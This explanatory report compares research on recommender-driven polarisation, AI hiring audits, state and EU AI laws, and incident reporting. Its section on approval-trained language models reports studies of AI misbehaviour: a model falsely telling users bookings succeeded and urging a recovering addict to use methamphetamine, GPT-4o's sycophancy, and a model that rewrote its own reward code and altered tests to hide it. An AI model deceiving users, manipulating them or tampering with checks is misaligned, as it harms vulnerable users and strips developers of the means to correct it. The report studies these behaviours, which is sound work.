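For Discrim-Eval and the biology test, $b = 0.332$ and $w = -0.875$, so the correlation between the two scores can be at most about 0.17. Among these models, fairer decisions about people were at best a poor guide to whether a model lacked dangerous biology knowledge. For BBQ questions without an answer in the text, the maximum is 0.78, so a close relationship is possible. Even that could arise simply because both scores tend to fall as ability rises, and reducing one model's bias might not change its knowledge of biology.

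## Polarisation and toxic speech from recommender systems

In most social media feeds, the software that chooses and ranks posts, called a recommender system, learns from how users react to what they see. This is a cruder signal than the preferences stated by raters who compare a language model's answers. The system predicts each user's reactions and puts the most engaging posts first. Critics blame this ranking for spreading abuse and dividing societies, and some add that a divided society will be worse at controlling advanced AI.

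### How feeds rank posts

In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A typical system multiplies the predicted probability $p_k$ of each action by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

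$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

The weights can change what people see. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes how Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, and gave them five times the weight of a like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1% chance of reacting to it with an emoji, but a 4% chance of liking a political rant and a 4% chance of giving it an angry face. The photograph scores $0.10 + 5 \times 0.01 = 0.15$ and the rant scores $0.04 + 5 \times 0.04 = 0.24$, so the rant comes first. With equal weights, the photograph would come first, with a score of 0.11 to the rant's 0.08. Critics said the real change spread misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed it, and users then received less of both.

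Ranking weights also affect what people write. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* explains that users want attention and status, so they repeat whatever behaviour the ranking rewards.

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 to find out which posts Twitter's ranking favoured. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. The table gives the differences between the two sets of ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary.

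| Rating | Ranked posts compared with latest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Users therefore liked the ranked political posts less than those they would have seen without ranking. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. At least for politics, engagement was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

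When Milli and colleagues simulated ranking posts by what users say they want, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

### Whether changing a feed changes its users

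A post can annoy someone briefly without changing how they feel about other people. To test for more lasting changes, researchers have altered people's feeds and then measured affective polarisation, or dislike of people on the other political side, often on a warmth scale from 0 to 100.

Academics and Meta together ran two of the largest experiments during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) kept the ranking but cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

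Two later experiments were run on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. They later published the work in *Science*. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to X's ranked feed or its chronological one.

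| Experiment | Users | Length of change | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | more than 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | none detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | none detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |
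| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | none detected |

The experiments differ most in what they changed. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they expected to cause hostility. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines, and a browser extension moved any post that expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

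A chronological feed is a much less targeted change. On Facebook it reduced uivil posts, but on both Meta platforms it increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. These changes could have cancelled each other out. Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw, but like-minded friends may post mostly about subjects other than politics. A third Meta experiment removed reshared posts, which did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

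Piccardi and colleagues found a small, imprecise effect. The 95% confidence interval for people who saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it nearly includes zero. The researchers point out that American affective polarisation took about three years to rise by as much as it fell in their experiment. But the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Users' anger and sadness changed while they were scrolling, but neither differed significantly in the final survey.

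In one study, cutting hostile posts by 91% had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. A larger study might detect a small loss of engagement, but these results give platforms little reason to say that showing fewer hostile posts would greatly reduce it.

Gauthier and colleagues found that a ranked feed can shift people's political opinions without changing how much they dislike the other party. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

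Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. X's ranking showed people more posts from conservative activists and far fewer from news organisations, and some people started following those activists. When users turn the ranking off, they still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow. This could help explain why Guess and colleagues, who only switched ranking off, found no effect on attitudes. But the X users who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, only about a quarter of the total, may have been easier to influence.

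All these experiments could also miss effects on society as a whole. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and note that a control group is never fully isolated, because its members still encounter people whose feeds changed. If politicians and journalists have learned from years of ranking to write angrily, changing one person's feed won't undo that. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, the participants became less politically polarised but also knew less about the news. The experiments on feeds therefore make a large, quick effect on the average user unlikely, but they don't rule out a slower effect on everyone.

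### Facebook in Myanmar

An average can also hide a catastrophe in one place. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate and called for the prosecution of senior generals for genocide. The mission said Facebook was useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users regarded it as the internet.

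Facebook had ample warning that its platform could contribute to violence in Myanmar. In 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off a deadly riot in Mandalay. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. Military personnel spread propaganda against the Rohingya through pages disguised as entertainment sites. In 2018 Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

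The ranking's contribution is harder to establish. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company knew or should have known the danger. No experiment can separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of the posts themselves or the lack of moderators. The army had also persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived.

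Myanmar is still the best reason to take recommender systems seriously, even though they move the average American's feelings by only two degrees. A feed can contribute to an atrocity without changing most people's feelings if it helps an armed group recruit supporters or justify violence. But people did the killing, and no AI system gained power of its own. Hiring more Burmese-speaking moderators could have saved lives without making a future AI system easier to control.

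### From polarisation to takeover

A divisive feed would make takeover more likely by weakening politics only if several things happened in turn, and there is less evidence for each step than for the one before.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement shows people more hostile posts | Direct comparison of feeds on Twitter |
| Hostile posts make people dislike the other side more | One randomised field experiment, with an effect of about 2 degrees |
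| Hostility among voters causes political deadlock | No experiment |
| Deadlock leads to weaker rules for advanced AI | No experiment |
| Weaker rules allow AI systems to take over | Theoretical argument only |

Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore spread hostility partly by promoting political posts of all kinds.

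The third step is doubtful because American polarisation has many causes. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro reported in 2017 that it had grown fastest among older people, who used the internet and social media least. Hostility may also influence political behaviour less than it seems to. Voelkel and colleagues tested three ways of making Americans feel warmer towards the other party in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (2023). All three worked, but they did not clearly reduce support for undemocratic candidates or political violence. The experiment measured citizens' attitudes, not what legislators do.

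The fourth step assumes that AI rules are, or will become, a partisan issue. So far the American public is less divided on AI than on many other subjects. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A Gallup survey that year found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI.

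But that vote only stopped a proposal. Passing a new law requires far more agreement, and a bill can fail even when most voters in both parties like the idea. Public agreement may also fade. Americans split along party lines over masks and vaccines within months of the first COVID-19 cases, and the word "safety" has already picked up partisan associations from disputes over biased AI. Polarisation could therefore become a bigger obstacle to AI rules than it is now.

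The last step is also uncertain, because a government could pass strict rules that fail, or a company could prevent misalignment without any rules. As with other risk factors, a small change in hostility would matter only if the later steps had very strong effects.

### The case for protecting public information

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen have a better argument than this chain, because theirs does not depend on any particular AI bill. They argue that damaged public information weakens a society's response to many kinds of emergency. Polarised voters could elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and a badly informed public could be easier to deceive. Convincing fakes also make it easier for guilty people to dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated.

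The argument is most convincing for pandemics, when millions of people have to decide whether to stay at home or accept a vaccine. During COVID-19, many of them encountered false claims on social media. Preventing a takeover depends much more on a few AI companies and the officials who oversee them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of their argument reflects this difference. It links social media directly to biological and environmental risks and to poor political decisions in general, but its specific route to misaligned AI is an arms race between states.

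Evidence that social media has badly damaged public knowledge is also weaker than many people assume. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) reviews research showing that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media and that Americans seldom share it. A study that followed American adults in 2016 found no clear relation between using Facebook and believing political falsehoods. Still, the specialists in the Delphi study did not regard false information as negligible, and false beliefs are only one kind of damage. People with accurate beliefs could still distrust the government too much to follow its advice.

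Protecting public information could therefore slightly reduce several catastrophic risks. That would justify some of the work on healthier feeds, but it gives no reason to expect this work to help against takeover in particular.

### Systems that learn to change their users

Recommender systems have a second connection to takeover that does not depend on politics. A feed that maximises engagement optimises a measurable substitute for what people value, much like the cleaning robot that switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess. The feed can also improve its score by changing the person whose reactions it predicts, which the robot can't do.

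An invented example shows why it might do so. Suppose a calm user clicks on 50% of ordinary posts and 30% of enraging ones, but becomes angry after seeing two enraging posts and then clicks on 80% of further enraging ones. Over ten posts, an ordinary feed gets five clicks on average, and a feed of only enraging posts gets $2 \times 0.3 + 8 \times 0.8 = 7$. A system that maximises total clicks over the ten posts would therefore learn to make the user angry, whereas one that maximises only the next click would never show the first enraging post, because a calm user is less likely to click on it than on an ordinary one.

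Evans and Kasirzadeh demonstrated this in a simulation for *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). Without being programmed to do so, their system learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users were easier to satisfy later. But the result depends on the simulated users, whose opinions the researchers had made easy to shift.

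Systems that predict only immediate reactions have less incentive to change their users. But companies also test different versions of a feed and keep the ones that bring users back. This could favour a version that makes people more predictable or more dependent, even if the software only predicts reactions to the next post. In 2019 David Krueger and colleagues described such hidden incentives, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite their work as a reason to think feeds may shift people's preferences. No published experiment shows that a major platform's feed has learned to change users because doing so improves its results. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's ranking changed people's opinions, but not that it did so because changed opinions raised engagement.

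If a feed learned to manipulate people, it would, like the systems in takeover arguments, influence them against their interests because that served its objective, though no developer had intended it. But a feed that can only rank posts would lack most of what a takeover requires. It couldn't acquire money, copy itself or resist being switched off.

### Language models trained for approval

Chatbots have more ways to influence people than social media feeds do. Li and colleagues compare the two and note that a feed mostly arranges existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection. It can also ask questions and, in some products, remember the answers for the next conversation. They present this as a reason to look for stronger effects and do not claim to have measured any.

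Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users. The model learned to tell users it had made bookings when the booking system had failed. In one conversation, it encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week at work. Two of the researchers, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, also worked on the Twitter audit.

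Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model also learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. An average over all users would hide this, as an average over training examples can hide a neglected group. Using a second model to remove harmful answers from the training data sometimes helped, but sometimes the first model learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly failed to detect the problem.

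*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar experiment on social media posts. Training models to win over a simulated audience raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models had been told to be truthful. In both experiments, other language models played the users. Real people might be less gullible or might reward different kinds of manipulation.

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, validated people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control.

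OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the numerical results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. The episode shows that approval from real users can reinforce behaviour that developers don't want. It does not show that the model planned to manipulate anyone. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so user ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

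Users' approval is unreliable partly because people enjoy flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains on such ratings, or keeps the version people return to most, will tend to make its model more sycophantic.

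The most direct evidence of a connection to more dangerous behaviour comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, first by flattering users' political views and later in more serious ways, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

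The rate was low, about one in 700, and the model had already practised several kinds of cheating, so the result does not show that flattery alone leads to tampering. But a model tampering with its own reward is closer to what catastrophic-risk researchers fear than anything a feed has done, because it takes away the developers' means of correcting the system.

Training on approval is therefore a better place than polarisation to look for an intervention that serves both fields. A method that stopped models from exploiting approval could protect vulnerable users now and might also prevent models from learning to deceive their developers. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update protected vulnerable users, but nobody has measured the effect on deception.

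The link to takeover would be much stronger if a capable model, trained only on ratings from real users, began to hide its manipulation from its developers or to interfere with retraining. It would be stronger still if the model did this in tasks with no user to please, and continued after ordinary safety training. For polarisation, researchers would still have to show that hostile feeds had divided voters by party over AI rules, and that legislators had then blocked safeguards both parties used to support.

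## Audits, incident reports and laws that cover both

One regulator could inspect both hiring programs and the most capable AI models, but it would reduce harm only if its inspections worked. An early test of compulsory AI audits began in July 2023, when New York City became the first place in the world to require them for commercial hiring software.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

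The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of men and 18% of women, the impact ratio for women is

$$\frac{0.18}{0.30} = 0.60.$$

That is below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes the figure can keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

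Some tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 130 are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that employers using the same tool often set different cut-offs.

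In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Nobody knows how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

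The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

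Gerchick and her co-authors searched for much longer and found 116 audits, 53% of which had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier count, since one low ratio among many is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

Even a good ratio may mean little, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose $n$ women applied and $s$ of them advanced, but another $x$ applicants didn't give their sex. If all $x$ were women, the true selection rate for women would lie somewhere in the range

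$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

If 27 of 100 women advanced and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the true rate for women could be anywhere from 18%, if all 50 were women who did not advance, to 51%, if all 50 were women who did. If 30% of men advanced, the published ratio would be 0.90, but the true ratio could be 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 if all the missing applicants were counted against the group in this way. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the rest.

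Other audits hardly tested the tool. The law allows artificial test data when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors generated the scores with a random-number function. Employers may also pool their data, so in theory a company could publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

The city did little to catch such problems. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. That department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.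 The city also relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, according to a later state report described by City & State (2026).

In *Null Compliance*, one employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour. But the published audits can't show whether hiring became fairer.

### What auditors need

In New York, employers choose and pay their auditors. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in an experiment on pollution audits in India. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut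 their pollution. The same arrangement could work for AI audits of either kind, though nobody has tried it.

Auditors also need access to the software, but most employers lease it, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the code or training data, and the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules don't specify how auditors get access, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. It is also unclear whether they should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

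The audits are also narrow in scope, covering race and sex but not age or disability. They measure who advances but not what pay the tool recommends, so they would miss pay gaps like those Gerszberg and colleagues found.

### Audits of frontier developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of companies that build the most capable AI models, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither requires an outside audit.

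The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, avoids some of New York City's mistakes.

| | New York City hiring audits | Illinois frontier audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Employers that decide their tool is covered | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over $10^{26}$ operations |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Whether the developer follows the Act and its own safety plan |
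| Access | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Minimum acceptable result | None | None, since the developer sets its own risk thresholds |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |

Whether a developer in Illinois must be audited depends on computing power and revenue, so it can't avoid an audit by redescribing how it uses its model. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. But the developer still picks the auditor and may restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. No audits will take place before 2028, so there is no evidence yet about how well they work.

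The Illinois auditors will examine a company's procedures more than the dangers of its model. A company that set lenient risk thresholds and kept to them could pass, even if its model were unsafe. New York's audits, by contrast, measure a harm directly, but often with poor data.

The Illinois audit does not cover bias or privacy. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A lending model that wrongly refused loans to a million people would not qualify, nor would an ordinary leak of users' conversations.

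AI companies have also voluntarily promised outside scrutiny. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him, ANI reported. The commitment was part of a plan to control the pace of the most advanced AI, which is mainly a catastrophic-risk aim. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. The accord has no legal force. A general promise of evaluation also does not commit a company to testing for bias or privacy harms.

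The European Union's Digital Services Act is closer to a joint audit, though it concerns online platforms. Services with more than 45 million users in the EU must hire independent auditors and assess their systemic risks, which include discrimination and loss of privacy as well as threats to public security. Meßmer and Degeling propose turning each broad risk into a scenario that auditors can test, such as whether a feed shows too much self-harm content to a young adult in crisis. Auditors could use the same procedure to test whether a platform shows job advertisements mainly to men. Meßmer and Degeling also warn that, without clear guidelines, platforms could use weak audits to legitimise what they already do, which is known as audit-washing.

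### Discrimination and catastrophe in state law

Illinois has a separate law on discrimination by AI. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) describes HB 3773, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. The amendment prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postal codes as a proxy for those groups. Its protections include age, disability and pregnancy, so it covers more kinds of discrimination than New York City's audits do.

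Illinois's amended Human Rights Act doesn't require bias audits, as the human resources association SHRM notes in *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. The state therefore bans discriminatory results but doesn't make employers check for them, while it requires audits of frontier developers but doesn't ban dangerous models. The difference makes some sense, because a rejected applicant can complain after the event and investigators can compare thousands of past decisions, whereas after a catastrophe it would be too late to start collecting evidence. But victims of discrimination often don't know what an employer's software did, so they would benefit from advance checks too.

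The two laws also rely on different officials. The state's Department of Human Rights issues guidance on employment discrimination, while developers report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Those offices may pass reports of AI incidents to other state agencies, but they don't have to.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the new version concentrates on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

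The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation (the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new rules are due to start in January 2027, but a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The senator behind both laws told reporters that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the first (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

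Colorado weakened its rules on AI discrimination within two months of Illinois strengthening its rules on catastrophic AI risk. Different legislatures made these decisions, and critics of Colorado's rules objected to the burden on innovation, so the timing is not good evidence that one aim crowds out the other.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses both aims, mostly in separate parts. One part covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Companies that build systems for these uses must check their training data for bias. Public bodies and some private companies that use the systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, which include privacy and equal treatment. Another part covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models must test them for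 dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The two parts now have different timetables. The systemic-risk duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The rules for high-risk uses were also due in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

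Some protections for rights started earlier. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain practices, including building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the web.

The Act's parts also overlap, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. In practice, the Commission's 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, puts catastrophic risks first. It names four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they don't always have to assess discrimination. The Commission could put more weight on discrimination without a new law.

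### Incident reports

Some harms appear only after a system is in use, so legislators have also begun to require incident reports. In Illinois, a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Illinois General Assembly defined these incidents narrowly, so loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state might therefore never hear about a model that escaped control for a day without hurting anyone, even though a report of the near miss could help other developers prevent something worse.

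Anyone can report an incident, but the state has to review only the developers' reports. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. From 2029 the emergency management agency will publish an annual summary without names.

The EU AI Act has a wider definition of a serious incident. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The maker of a discriminatory hiring system and the maker of an AI system that shut down a power station could therefore have to use the same reporting procedure. This procedure is one of the clearest legal examples of an institution designed for both aims. It has no real record yet because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

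Until then, much of the public record comes from voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020 and relies largely on news stories. One entry concerns Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition program matched him to a shoplifter. Such a case can enter the database because the victim knows what happened. A job applicant whom a biased program rejects may never find out, and a near miss inside an AI laboratory stays secret unless the company or an employee discloses it. The number of entries for each kind of harm is therefore a poor guide to how common that harm is.

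### Protection for outside researchers

The best evidence that scrutiny can reduce a harm comes from audits by outside researchers. After *Gender Shades* exposed the errors that commercial programs made on darker-skinned women, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies named in the first study had cut their error rates for these women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study hadn't tested had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The difference suggests that public exposure pushed the named companies to improve, although this wasn't a randomised experiment.

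Researchers who run such audits can face legal trouble. Testing a job site for discrimination may require fake accounts, which most sites forbid. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms of service in this way is not a crime under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still shut researchers out, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertisements on its platform.

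*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The promise would protect researchers who test for racial bias as well as those who test whether a model helps with weapons. That would make it a good candidate for a shared intervention, though no one has measured its effect on either harm.

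American law offers outside researchers little equivalent protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting researchers who study bias and other problems in generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' control over their own services. The Illinois Act protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but not researchers outside the company. The Digital Services Act goes further by letting approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, which include both discrimination and threats to public security.

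### Institutes whose mandates changed

Governments have also created institutes with broad mandates and later narrowed those mandates. When the United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said it would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities became serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes that already cause harm, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

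The American change removed the broader language of AI safety as well as fairness. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued new instructions to scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. The instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or AI fairness, and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

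The narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is reasonable as long as someone else assesses bias and privacy. A specialised institute can hire people with the right expertise and may do its remaining work better. The UK decision is harder to defend on those grounds alone, because the institute already had researchers studying AI's effects on society.

One institution may still be able to handle both aims, but these decisions show that a government can drop one of them with little more than an announcement if the mandate has no basis in law. The EU had to pass new legislation to change its timetable, but it still delayed the main rules on biased hiring systems by 16 months.

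## Where the two aims conflict

Even an institution with both aims in its mandate would sometimes have to choose between them. To find one user planning an attack, for example, an AI company has to search the conversations of millions who aren't. Better design can ease some of these conflicts, but others still require a choice between values.

### What companies keep and who can read it

Some misuse cannot be detected from a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. An espionage campaign may also become visible only when someone compares many requests, which requires storing them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore stored all prompts and answers from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days. This includes data from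 most businesses that had arranged for it to store nothing, though some can apply different safeguards and keep that arrangement.

The table combines this rule with the periods for consumer accounts in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Consumer chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days |
| Business use of Mythos-class models | 30 days |
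| Chats that the user lets Anthropic train on | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Chats that its safety systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

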